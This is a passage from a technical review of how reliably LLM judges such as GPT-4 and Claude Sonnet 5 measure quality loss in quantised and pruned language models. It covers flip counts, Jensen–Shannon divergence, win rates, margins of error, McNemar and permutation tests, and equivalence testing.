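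Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), who introduced the 4-bit Guanaco chatbots in *QLoRA*, collected human ratings alongside GPT-4's on the Vicuna questions. The two rankings of the chatbots had a Spearman correlation of 0.55, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. For individual answers they used Fleiss's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

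Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.25 between GPT-4 and the human majority, and 0.42 among the human raters. The human raters agreed less when both systems were strong. GPT-4's ratings thus matched how people ranked the chatbots moderately well, but only weakly predicted which of two answers people preferred.

Von Rad and colleagues more recently found much higher agreement on an easier task. For UniComp, their benchmark for compressed models, they compared automatic labels with human ones on 200 answers. GPT-4o matched the human label in 97% of cases (κ = 0.957), and a smaller classifier that detects harmful responses matched it in 91% (κ = 0.714). The gap in kappa is wider than the gap in raw agreement because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which the reported figures imply is about 30% for GPT-4o's labels and nearly 70% for the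 classifier's. The labels come from reliability tests, which cover matters such as whether a model refuses a harmful request or leaks private data. These questions often have a clear answer, so the 97% supports using GPT-4o to count such failures, but not to distinguish a score of 7.4 from 7.0 on MT-Bench.

### Flips and the direction of change

Human ratings are expensive, so most studies compare GPT-4's scores with cheaper measures. Dutta and colleagues distinguish *capability metrics*, such as accuracy or perplexity, which measure how good a model is, from *distance metrics*, which measure how much a compressed model differs from its parent. They prefer distance metrics for compression because the compressed model is supposed to replace its parent without users noticing.

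Their main distance metric is the share of flips:

$$\text{flips} = \frac{\text{right to wrong} + \text{wrong to right}}{\text{all questions}}$$

A change from one wrong answer to another does not count as a flip, though including such changes would raise the multiple-choice figures by another 20% to 40%. Across seven tasks and several quantisation methods, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the dense model's, while flips reached 13.6%. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights caused almost no flips.

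The gains nearly balance the losses, even though random damage should mostly destroy correct answers, since a four-option question has three wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the *top margin*, the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices. Compression disturbs most probabilities by a similar amount, which changes the answer only if the margin is small. Models usually have larger margins when they are right, so their correct answers are less likely to change. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and compression spoils 5% of these but corrects 10% of the other 300. The model loses 35 correct answers and gains 30, so accuracy falls only from 70% to 69.5%, although 6.5% of the answers have flipped.

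The gains do not mean the model has learned anything, because random noise can also produce gains. When Dutta and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B, its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems went from 49.4% to 49.0%, and 8.2% of its answers flipped. On a science test, its accuracy rose from 53.2% to 53.5%, and 6.1% of its answers flipped.

The study used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to grade the compressed models on MT-Bench and test whether flips matter to users. Models with many flips scored clearly worse than their parents, and the study reports a high correlation between flips and MT-Bench scores. This is useful support for GPT-4 as a judge, because flips are counted from answer keys, without a judge. However, some of the correlation may reflect model size. Llama-2-70B-chat had 5.6% flips on MMLU after 4-bit quantisation, and the 7B model had 1.6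 times as many. Larger models also tend to score higher on MT-Bench before compression, so the fair comparison is between flips and each model's loss against its own parent.

A distance metric cannot show whether a change is good or bad. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) therefore splits flips into *drops*, where only the reference model is right, and *leapfrogs*, where only the quantised model is. If V is the number of flips, f the share of them that are leapfrogs, and N the number of questions, then

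$$\text{quantised score} = \text{reference score} + \frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

In the example above, V is 65 and f is 30/65, so the second term is −5/1,000, which is the half point of lost accuracy. The paper applies this split to coding, tool use, instruction following and mathematics as well as multiple-choice questions. Drops and leapfrogs correspond to losses and wins in a pairwise comparison, so a study that reports wins, ties and losses against the dense model also shows how much open-ended answers changed and in which direction.

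### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Flips need questions with right answers. Another kind of distance metric compares the probabilities that two models give to the next token, and works on any text. The basic measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence), which for two distributions P and Q is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical. Dutta and colleagues found that it ranks quantised models almost exactly as flips do, with a Spearman correlation of 0.981 on MMLU. But KL(P‖Q) generally differs from KL(Q‖P), and it becomes infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that P allows. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average M:

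$$\mathrm{JS}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Suppose the dense model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the compressed model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. M is then 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms, the two KL terms are about 0.092 and 0.081, so the divergence is about 0.086. The maximum is about 0.693, which occurs when no token has a nonzero probability under both models.

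Khanal and Capone pruned Llama-2-7B with three methods and measured the divergence on 5,000 instructions. At 50% sparsity, SparseGPT raised perplexity by only 1.4% and Wanda by 6.5%, but word overlap with the reference answers, measured by ROUGE-1, fell by 34% with SparseGPT and 43% with Wanda. As sparsity increased, the divergence rose steadily and GPT-4's scores fell, while perplexity barely changed until about 50% sparsity. They conclude that the divergence is a cheaper substitute for GPT-4's grades.

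Khanal and Capone's evidence is weaker than it sounds because they compare the curves by eye and do not report a correlation coefficient. Any two quantities that change steadily with sparsity will produce matching curves, even if neither can distinguish a good pruning method from a bad one at the same sparsity. The divergence did poorly at distinguishing methods. Up to 50% sparsity, SparseGPT moved further from the dense model than Wanda did, yet it performed better on the tasks. Khanal and Capone suggest that SparseGPT's adjustment of the surviving weights acts like a little extra training, which changes the model without necessarily harming it. Light magnitude pruning also improved some task scores while the divergence rose.

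Divergence and ROUGE-1 agreed better in the comparison of calibration data. Calibrating SparseGPT on instructions instead of general web text reduced the divergence at 50% sparsity from 0.143 to 0.079 and raised ROUGE-1 from 34% below the dense model's score to 6% above it. But the dense model, which had no chat training, scored only 0.119, so the apparent gain is relative to a very low baseline.

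### People and GPT-4 on the same quantised answers

*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) contains the most direct test of GPT-4 as a judge of compression. The team quantised Command R+, Cohere's 103-billion-weight model, and compared its answers with the 16-bit model's in French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean, using 150 difficult prompts and 150 easier ones in each language. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo and native-level speakers judged the same pairs of answers, and a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, also scored them. Both GPT-4 and the human raters saw the answers in random order.

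These are the quantised model's win rates against the 16-bit model, averaged over the four languages:

| Quantised copy | Prompts | People | GPT-4 | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | Difficult | 48.6% | 49.1% | 50.8% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | Difficult | 48.2% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| 4-bit weights | Difficult | 44.8% | 44.0% | 46.2% |
| 8-bit weights | Easier | 50.9% | 50.3% | 49.3% |
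| 8-bit weights and activations | Easier | 47.6% | 48.0% | 47.5% |
| 4-bit weights | Easier | 48.0% | 45.2% | 47.7% |

(The copy with 8-bit activations used SmoothQuant, a method that makes activations easier to quantise.)

On average, GPT-4 came within a point of the human win rate in five of the six rows. Its verdicts did not show a smaller loss than the human ones, although the formula for an imperfect judge suggests they might. This may be because the human verdicts were about equally noisy.

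For individual languages, GPT-4's win rates barely agree with people's. For the 8-bit weights and the difficult prompts, GPT-4 gave the Korean answers a win rate of 53.7% and people gave them 44.0%, while in Spanish GPT-4 gave 44.9% and people gave 50.3%. Over all 24 combinations of language, copy and prompt set, the correlation between the two sets of win rates is about 0.14. This doesn't show that GPT-4 is a bad judge, because with 150 prompts chance alone can move a win rate by about eight points in either direction, and most of the 24 results lie within eight points of 50%. With that much noise, even two otherwise perfect measures of a small difference would look nearly unrelated.

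Marchisio and colleagues conclude from a comparison with benchmarks that automatic metrics severely underestimate the damage. For the 4-bit copy, automatic tests in Japanese showed an average loss of 1.7%, while human ratings showed a loss of 16.0% on the difficult prompts. In French the figures were 0.3% and 16.6%.

The two percentages are on different scales, however. The 16.0% is the distance of the win rate from 50%, divided by 50, so it corresponds to a win rate of 42%. A model whose answers were all very slightly worse than its parent's could lose every comparison, a drop of 100% on this scale, with hardly any fall in accuracy. Flips can be used to convert one scale into the other. On the Japanese version of MMLU, the 4-bit copy's accuracy fell from 64.4% to 62.8%. If 10% of the answers flipped, a plausible figure for 4-bit weights, then 5.8% went from right to wrong and 4.2% from wrong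 to right. If unchanged answers are treated as ties and left out, the copy would have won 4.2 of every 10 comparisons, also 42%. So in Japanese the benchmark and the human ratings may reflect much the same damage.

The same conversion doesn't work for French, where MMLU accuracy fell only from 68.0% to 67.6%. Assuming 10% flips, the win rate would be 48%, but it was 41.7% with human judges and 44.8% with GPT-4. Either the French answers got worse in ways that multiple-choice questions don't test, or the result on the 150 prompts was low by chance.

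The benchmarks also suggested that the 4-bit copy loses more in languages with non-Latin scripts, an average of 1.4% compared with 0.4% for the others. But the human raters found nearly equal losses on the difficult prompts, 10.3% and 10.6%. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) also found no disproportionate loss when it quantised Llama-3.3-70B with a different method, calibrated on English text, and tested it on multilingual versions of a benchmark called MixEval. Calibration text in other languages did not help. The paper notes that without native speakers it is hard to measure how natural the answers sound, and this is where a judge might add most to a benchmark.

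### Arena-Hard and coding tests

A larger set of prompts reduces the noise. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, tested quantised Llama-3.1 models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which a language model judges the answers. Its rankings agree 89% with human rankings, but this figure concerns the order of different chatbots, not verdicts on single answers. Each model went through the test twice, with these scores:

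| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit floating point | 8-bit integers | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 25.1, 26.5 | 26.8, 26.9 | 27.6, 26.7 | 23.4, 24.6 |
| 70B | 55.8, 58.2 | 57.6, 57.8 | 56.0, 56.6 | 57.1, 56.8 |
| 405B | 67.3, 67.5 | 66.3, 67.6 | 64.3, 64.8 | 66.5, 66.4 |

The two runs of the dense 70B model differ by 2.4 points, more than most of the gaps between a dense model and its quantised copies. Kurtić and colleagues note that all the 95% confidence intervals overlap and describe the quantised models as competitive, but overlapping intervals do not prove that the models are equally good. The 4-bit copy of the 8B model averages 24.0, against 25.8 for the dense 8B model, a 7% loss that, if real, would exceed LLM-KICK's 5% tolerance.

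Academic benchmarks suggest that some of these small differences are real. Kurtić and colleagues also averaged scores on six academic tests, which covered subjects such as advanced mathematics and instruction following. At all three model sizes, these averages rank the three quantised formats in the same order as Arena-Hard. For the 405B model, both rank 8-bit floating point first, 4-bit weights second and 8-bit integers last. Random rankings would have a 1 in 216 chance of matching at all three sizes. (This comparison uses the scores of the individual runs, because the paper's main table swaps two of the 70B averages.) An easier set of academic tests matches Arena-Hard at only two of the three sizes, so the agreement is encouraging but not conclusive.

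Kurtić and colleagues also measured how much quantisation changed the answers. With random sampling off, answers from the quantised 70B and 405B models had an average ROUGE-1 overlap of 0.7 with the dense model's answers, and scored 0.96 out of 1 for similarity of meaning. The 8B model scored 0.62 and 0.95. So quantisation changed much of the wording but had little effect on the meaning or the judge's scores.

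Kurtić and colleagues report that users doubted the quantised Llama-3.1-405B when it came out, but that later votes on Chatbot Arena showed almost no loss. These votes are consistent with the Arena-Hard scores for 8-bit floating point.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Quantized Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, first published in 2024) tested models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. On MT-Bench, quantisation clearly lowered scores in coding and in science and technology, but reasoning scores sometimes rose. These rises do not necessarily mean that quantisation improved the models' reasoning. MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, which give each model 20 scores, so a few lucky answers can raise an average. A judge without a reference solution may also pass faulty reasoning.

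Kurtić and colleagues object that this study ran no open-ended tests on the 405B model and reported no 16-bit scores for it, which leaves the effect of quantisation at that size unclear. They also trace some of the reported damage to poor settings. The study found that the 405B model scored 10 points lower on academic tests with 8-bit integers than with 8-bit floating point, but they reduced the gap to 0.7 points with better tuning. Even when a judge or benchmark measures a loss correctly, the loss may be due to poor settings rather than the compression method itself.

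### Errors planted on purpose

Agreement with people does not show how many errors a judge overlooks, because people overlook errors too. A more direct test is to insert a known fault into a good answer and see whether the judge lowers its score. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models that researchers often use as judges in this way. It used 2,400 altered answers with 22 kinds of fault, which affected factual accuracy, instruction following, reasoning or the coherence of long texts. On average, the judges missed the drop in quality in more than half the cases. They did better when the prompt contained a reference answer.

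Compression causes all four types of damage: false facts, missed instructions, faulty steps in mathematics, and loops or broken-off answers. The first three are the most worrying when a model is the judge, because the rest of the answer can still be clear and well organised. Loops and broken-off text are easier to detect. Planted errors only approximate compression damage, because they usually appear alone in an otherwise good answer. A badly compressed model may make several mistakes at once, which gives the judge more chances to detect one.

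Missed errors do not cancel out when a researcher subtracts the compressed model's score from the dense model's. Suppose the dense model makes a serious error in 10 of 100 answers and its compressed copy in 20. A judge that detects half of them finds 5 and 10, so the measured increase is half the true one. If compression mainly adds subtle errors, which the judge detects less often than the dense model's errors, the measured increase is even smaller. A researcher could find out which kinds of error a given judge misses by planting errors in a few dozen of the dense model's answers.

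### When the judge and a benchmark disagree

If GPT-4 rates a compressed model's responses as worse than the original's but a benchmark shows no loss, the benchmark may have missed the damage or GPT-4 may be wrong. Both happen, and other evidence can often show which is the case.

The 4-bit Llama-2-70B-chat lost points on MT-Bench but hardly any on MMLU. The judge was probably right to score it lower, since people who read its answers found specific faults.

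Tests that run the model's code can also support a judge's verdict. Kurtić and colleagues compared 4-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B made with GPTQ and AWQ. The AWQ copy scored 0.2 points higher on the academic tests, and the GPTQ copy scored 1.7 points higher on Arena-Hard, a difference that could easily be chance. But the GPTQ copy also solved 67.1% of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 63.0% for the AWQ copy, and it led by three points on a second coding test. These results don't depend on anyone's opinion, so they make the judge's preference for GPTQ more credible, at least for prompts that involve code.

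By contrast, GPT-4 gave the Spanish answers from Marchisio and colleagues' 8-bit copy a win rate of 44.9% on the difficult prompts, which by itself would suggest real damage. People gave them 50.3%, and the benchmarks showed a loss of 0.1% or less. Storing weights in 8 bits changes a model very little, so GPT-4's low win rate is more likely due to chance or an error by the judge.

Several signs suggest that a loss reflects real damage: it grows as compression gets heavier, it also appears with a judge from another developer, and a reader can confirm that the faults the judge identifies are absent from the dense model's answer. A loss that appears at 8 bits and vanishes at 4 is probably noise. If the scores show a gain, judge error is the first explanation to check, though light pruning and task-specific calibration data sometimes do raise task scores.

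Agreement between GPT-4 and people doesn't always show that a verdict is right, because both can prefer a fluent answer with a false step to a clumsy but correct one. For some mathematics and reasoning questions, Zheng and colleagues let the experts see a reference solution, which the standard prompt does not give GPT-4. Where an answer can be checked against a solution or by running code, as Kaplan did to test the 7-point scale, that check should overrule both GPT-4 and the human vote.

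## Noise, sample size and calibration: how small a loss can be detected

Two sets of answers from the same model can get different scores by chance. For example, the dense 70B Llama's two runs on Arena-Hard were 2.4 points apart. A study can only detect a loss from compression larger than this kind of variation, so researchers need to know how much scores vary and why.

### Three sources of variation

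Suppose a researcher grades a dense model and its compressed copy on the same n questions and subtracts one score from the other on each question. Three things make these differences vary. A chatbot usually picks each token at random from the likely ones, so it writes a better answer on some attempts than on others. The judge may give the same text different scores. And compression harms some answers more than others, so the average loss depends on the questions. If each model answers every question k times and the judge grades every answer m times, the variance of the mean difference is roughly

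$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_q^2 + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_j^2}{km}\right)$$

where σ_q is the spread of the true loss across questions, σ_g the spread from generating the answers and σ_j the spread from judging them. Adding questions reduces all three terms, while grading the same answers again reduces only the last.

Kaplan measured the last two spreads for Qwen2.5-7B. When Claude Sonnet 5 rated the same answer twice on the seven-point scale, the difference between ratings had a standard deviation of 0.37. When it rated two separate answers by the same model to the same prompt, the standard deviation was 0.94. The variances are 0.14 and 0.88, so the judge's inconsistency accounts for about 15% of the variation between two answers. (Kaplan gives 8%, which appears to count the noise in only one of the two ratings.) Either way, most of the noise comes from the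 model that writes the answers. A perfectly consistent judge would narrow the margin of error by only about 8%.

The choice of questions matters more when compression does serious damage. The score differences had a standard deviation of 0.84 for a 4-bit copy, the same as in a test with no compression, and 1.14 for a 3-bit copy. If generation and judging were equally noisy in both cases, the 3-bit copy's true loss varied across questions with a standard deviation of about 0.77. For this copy, 80 questions give a margin of error of 0.25 points. Having every model answer each question three times lowers the margin to 0.20, but asking 240 different questions once each lowers it to 0.14 with the same number of answers.

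### Margins of error for 80 questions

The 95% confidence intervals for a mean difference and for a win rate w are approximately

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad w \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. With Kaplan's value of 0.84 and 80 questions, the margin for the mean is 1.96 × 0.84/√80, or about 0.18 points. For an even win rate it is about 11 percentage points, so a compressed model that wins 50% of 80 decided comparisons could have a true win rate anywhere from 39% to 61%. Ties change this margin. If half of the 80 comparisons are ties and count as half-wins, it is 7.7 points. If the researcher drops the ties, only 40 comparisons remain and it grows to 15.5.

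A study will miss a true loss of exactly 0.18 about half the time, because chance makes the measured loss too small as often as too large. To show up in four studies out of five, the loss has to be about 2.8 times the standard error (s_d/√n). The table assumes a standard deviation of 0.84 throughout:

| Questions | Margin for the mean difference | Margin for an even win rate | Loss that four in five studies detect |
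|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | ±0.18 | ±11.0 points | 0.26 |
| 160 | ±0.13 | ±7.7 points | 0.19 |
| 220 | ±0.11 | ±6.6 points | 0.16 |
| 500 | ±0.07 | ±4.4 points | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | ±0.05 | ±3.1 points | 0.07 |

Each MT-Bench category has only ten questions, which gives a margin of error of about 0.6 points. Most claims that compression lowers scores in one category but not another need far more questions to support them.

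These figures are for Claude Sonnet 5 on a seven-point scale. If GPT-4's scores vary proportionally on the ten-point scale, and each model answers once, the margin over 80 MT-Bench questions is about 0.3 points. In Li and colleagues' test of Llama-2-13B, the 4-bit copy's loss of 0.19 and the 8-bit copy's gain of 0.25 are both smaller than this margin. The 4-bit Llama-2-70B's losses of about 0.4 are slightly larger. This conversion is rough, and GPT-4's scores may well vary by a different amount.

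The tests of AWQ and OmniQuant had 160 trials because GPT-4 judged 80 pairs in both orders. It is tempting to put n = 160 into the formula, which gives a margin of 7.7 points. But both trials on a question use the same two answers, so a compressed model with the worse answer will tend to lose twice. If ρ is the correlation between the two verdicts, the trials are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{160}{1+\rho}$$

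independent ones. If GPT-4 never changed its verdict, ρ would be 1 and the second 80 trials would add nothing. When GPT-4 compared two answers by GPT-3.5, it gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs. With the other pairs counted as half-wins, this corresponds to about 123 independent trials and a margin of 8.8 points.

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) never count reversed presentations or repeated prompts as independent in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, their study of how to test judges. The simplest way to follow this rule is to average all the verdicts on each question, then calculate the standard deviation of the 80 averages. The 160 scores from MT-Bench's two turns also need averaging by question, because the second answer builds on the first.

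### A paired test for right and wrong answers

When every answer is either right or wrong, a study can test the direction of the flips. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. Let b be the number of answers that compression changes from right to wrong, and c the number it changes from wrong to right. If the compressed model is as accurate as its parent, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of at least b losses is then

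$$p = \sum_{i=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{i} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, do not affect p. In the earlier example, a model loses 35 correct answers out of 1,000 and gains 30, so p is about 0.31 and the loss could easily be chance. With the same proportions over 10,000 questions (350 losses and 300 gains), p is about 0.03. With only 80 questions and 10% flips, seven of the eight flips have to be losses before p falls below 0.05, which is a 7.5 percentage point drop in accuracy.

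Comparing the models question by question makes the test much more sensitive. If accuracy is 50% and 10% of answers flip between correct and incorrect, treating the two accuracy figures as independent gives a standard error about 2.2 times too large.

Kübler and colleagues applied the test to versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 questions. They began with changes that should not affect the model. Running the model again flipped 1.3% of the answers, and changing the software, processor type or number of processors flipped up to 2.8%. Computers round the results of long sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and eventually a token. This happens even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely token.

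A count of flips alone can therefore exaggerate the damage. A copy with 8-bit weights and activations had 8.7% flips but no loss of accuracy. Another copy kept the original weights but stored the attention cache (the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens) in 8 bits. It had 9.0% flips and lost 0.79 percentage points of accuracy (p of about 0.00002), because 1,241 answers changed from right to wrong and only 1,042 from wrong to right.

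Kübler and colleagues describe even a loss of 0.3 points as confidently detectable. Their example, Llama-3.3-70B with an 8-bit cache, lost 0.29 points on 20,282 questions, but the result was borderline. They combine the results from different benchmarks in three ways and flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05, so the risk of a false alarm can be as high as 15%. For this model, the p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. The same rule also flags a copy of the 8B model with 8-bit weights, which lost only 0.11 points. Two of its p-values were about 0.013, but the one for all questions pooled together was 0.21.

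For scores that can take more than two values, such as a judge's ratings, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test. In the usual paired form, the researcher gives each question's score difference a random sign, recalculates the mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a mean loss at least as large as the observed one. If a compressed model scores lower on every question in a five-question test, only one of the 32 possible sign patterns produces a loss that large, so p is about 0.03.

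They also suggest removing questions that are unlikely to flip. The dense model answered MMLU-Pro, a 12,032-question test, ten times with some randomness, and it was always right or always wrong on 5,604 questions. Removing such questions shortened the test by more than two fifths but kept 86% to 89% of the flips in two compressed versions. A study with a judge could save requests in the same way. But the average loss on the remaining questions would overstate the loss in ordinary use, and heavy compression might also damage the answers to the easy questions that were left out.

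### Kaplan's calibrated judge

In September 2026, Kaplan published a study that treats the judge as a measuring instrument. Before the judge is used to measure an unknown loss, its scores should show no loss where there is no difference and a loss where one is known to exist. Claude Sonnet 5 graded answers to 220 prompts: 40 requests for explanations in English, 40 in Chinese, 60 short Python functions, 40 arithmetic problems and 40 hard problems (27 in mathematics and 13 in programming). The answers came from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and modified versions of each.

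The unmodified model answered every prompt twice and each modified version answered once. If r is the modified version's rating on prompt i, and u₁ and u₂ are the unmodified model's ratings, the score is

$$D_i = r_i - \frac{u_{i1} + u_{i2}}{2}$$

Using a second answer from the unmodified model halves the variance that randomness in its answers adds to the score. In a pilot with only one answer from that model per prompt, a poor answer made every modified version look good on that prompt. The correlation between different versions' scores was 0.49 with one answer and 0.12 with two.

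The two answers also provide a *null comparison*. Both are sampled from the same model, so the true average difference between their scores is zero. For Qwen, the judge rated the second sample 0.05 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08.

Kaplan added another comparison with a true difference of zero, to test the software. In *speculative decoding*, a cheap model drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together, which saves time. The full model accepts a drafted token with probability

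$$\min\left(1, \frac{p_{\text{full}}}{p_{\text{draft}}}\right)$$

and otherwise picks a replacement from the tokens that the draft model had made too unlikely. Suppose the full model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, while the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The draft model proposes "yes" 80% of the time, and the full model accepts three quarters of these proposals, so "yes" appears 60% of the time. It accepts every "no" and replaces each rejected "yes" with "no", which brings "no" to 40%. The output has exactly the full model's probabilities, apart from rounding errors, so any loss points to a fault in the program. During development, this check exposed two faults that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality.

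In the final study, the speculative version scored +0.05 on Qwen but −0.14 on Llama, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.01. By chance alone, at least one of the four null comparisons on the two models would have an interval that excludes zero nearly one time in five. But a real fault is more plausible because the Llama difference came mainly from the hard problems, where the speculative version's answers averaged 1,185 tokens instead of 874. Kaplan could not find the cause of the difference.

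For the known losses, Kaplan used two versions of Qwen that ran only the first 15 of its 28 layers for each token. Earlier experiments had measured losses of 0.59 and 1.05 points for them. The judge's scores now gave losses of 1.07 and 1.67. The order was right, but both losses were well above the earlier ones, perhaps because the new prompts were harder and the models now sampled their tokens at random. These controls show that the judge can detect large losses, but they provide little evidence about losses of 0.2 or 0.3, which matter more for mild compression. A researcher could create a smaller known loss by mixing answers from two models. If a 3-bit copy loses 0.7 points on average, replacing a random 30% of the dense model's answers with the copy's should lower the mean by 0.21.

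### Results for 4-bit and 3-bit models

The table shows the average change in rating relative to the 16-bit model. The 4-bit copies use NF4, the format used for the Guanaco chatbots, and the 3-bit copies use HQQ, a method that needs no calibration data.

| Prompts | Qwen, 4-bit | Qwen, 3-bit | Llama, 4-bit | Llama, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English explanations | +0.09 | −0.46 | −0.11 | −1.49 |
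| Python functions | −0.06 | −0.84 | −0.17 | −3.11 |
| Arithmetic | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Chinese explanations | −0.16 | −0.91 | −0.12 | −2.02 |
| Hard problems | +0.24 | −1.11 | −0.01 | −1.86 |
| All 220 | +0.01 | −0.70 | −0.10 | −1.84 |

No 4-bit result differs significantly from zero, while the 3-bit copies lost quality on everything except arithmetic. The average over all prompts hides much of this variation. A developer would notice almost no loss when using the 3-bit Llama for simple sums but would find it close to useless for code. The sharp drop from 4 to 3 bits may be partly due to the change of method, and Kaplan notes that AWQ or GPTQ might give different results at 3 bits.

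For the hard problems, a program compared the mathematical answers with known solutions and ran the code. These are Qwen's results:

| Version | Mathematics, out of 27 | Programs that pass all tests, out of 13 | Same outcome as the first 16-bit sample, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, first sample | 19 | 8 | – |
| 16-bit, second sample | 15 | 7 | 31 |
| 4-bit | 18 | 6 | 35 |
| 3-bit | 12 | 2 | 27 |

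The unmodified model solved 19 mathematical problems on its first attempt and 15 on its second. A study with only the first sample could have mistaken a four-problem drop in a compressed copy for damage. The 3-bit copy solved 12, only three fewer than the unmodified model's second attempt, so the failed programs are clearer evidence of harm.

The program's checks also support the judge's scores. On Qwen's hard problems, Claude Sonnet 5 scored correct answers 6.07 on average and wrong ones 2.45, and it never scored a wrong answer 6 or higher. The older judges that Doddapaneni and colleagues tested missed more than half of the errors planted in good answers. Claude Sonnet 5 is much newer, but a wrong final number is also easier to catch than a false statement in an explanation, and no program checked the explanations.

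Every answer by the 16-bit Qwen to the arithmetic problems scored 7, the maximum, so ratings on these problems cannot show an improvement over it. They can still show a loss. The version that ran 15 layers without further correction got eight of the 40 problems wrong, and its rating fell by 1.24 points. These results do not support Kaplan's conclusion that ratings cannot measure performance on this kind of question.

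### "Not significantly different" and "equivalent"

A measured loss that does not differ significantly from zero may only mean that the study was too small. If ten questions give a measured loss of 0.2 with a margin of error of 0.6, the true loss could be 0.8. To show that two models are equivalent, a researcher has to decide how large a difference would matter, then show that the true difference is probably smaller.

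Kaplan chose 0.3 points before the main study and called a version equivalent if its 90% confidence interval lay entirely between −0.3 and +0.3. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a loss of 0.3 or more and one against a gain of 0.3 or more. The two questions, whether there is a difference and whether it is small enough to ignore, can have any combination of answers:

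| Comparison with the 16-bit model | Difference and 95% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4-bit, all prompts | +0.01 (−0.10 to +0.12) | No | Yes |
| Qwen, 4-bit, Chinese | −0.16 (−0.42 to +0.10) | No | Undetermined |
| Llama, speculative decoding, all prompts | −0.14 (−0.27 to −0.01) | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen, 3-bit, all prompts | −0.70 (−0.85 to −0.55) | Yes | No |

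Kaplan concludes that 4-bit models are indistinguishable from full precision to within 0.3 points in every domain, but the detailed results are weaker. The 4-bit Qwen was equivalent in English explanations, Python and arithmetic, but the results for Chinese and hard problems were inconclusive. The 4-bit Llama was equivalent over all prompts combined, but arithmetic was the only individual domain in which equivalence was shown. If the 4-bit Qwen's true loss on hard problems is zero, a study would need about 120 of them, three times as many as Kaplan used, to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

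An average score within 0.3 points of the original model's can also hide serious failures. A compressed model loses 0.3 points on average if 5% of its answers fall from 7 to 1, or if 30% of its answers fall by one point. Reporting the share of answers that fall by three points or more would distinguish these two cases.

LLM-KICK's 5% tolerance does not account for the margin of error, as an equivalence test would. Vicuna-7B pruned to 20% sparsity with Wanda passed with a loss of 0.22 points, against a limit of 0.39. If the margin was about 0.3, as estimated above for 80 questions, the true loss could be as high as 0.5.

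### What a null comparison cannot reveal

Even a heavily biased judge should pass the null comparison, in which both samples come from the dense model. If a judge gives points only for length, the expected difference is zero because both samples have the same average length. The bias appears only when a compressed model writes longer or shorter answers, and then it looks like a change in quality. This could have had little effect on Qwen's scores in Kaplan's study, since its answers averaged 395 tokens at 16 bits, 406 at 4 bits and 414 at 3 bits. The 3-bit Llama's answers grew more, from about 445 tokens to 495, partly through repetition.

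A judge can also pass a test on identical answers because it fails to notice differences. Usami and colleagues tested judges on pairs of identical answers, where the only correct verdict is a tie, and on pairs from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that labels one answer as better. They used 102 questions and two prompts, a neutral one and one that told the judge to be strict about declaring a winner. Qwen2.5-32B called all 102 identical pairs ties under both prompts. On the labelled pairs, it chose the better answer in 82% of trials with the neutral prompt but only 59% with the strict one, mostly because its ties rose from 1 to 67 out of 204. The two prompts look equally good on identical answers, but the strict one would miss far more of the damage from compression.

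In a larger test with 485 questions, Qwen3.5-35B with the strict prompt chose the better answer in 80% of trials overall, but in only 58 of 154 trials (38%) on questions about following precise instructions. This weakness matters for judging compressed models, since quantised ones sometimes write well but miss an instruction, and this judge would often fail to penalise them.

As a judge, Llama-3.1-8B called all 40 pairs of identical non-blank answers ties, but it picked a winner in all 80 pairs where both answers were empty or blank. A heavily pruned model may return nothing, so researchers should handle blank answers with a fixed rule instead of sending them to the judge.

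### Repeated verdicts and other judges

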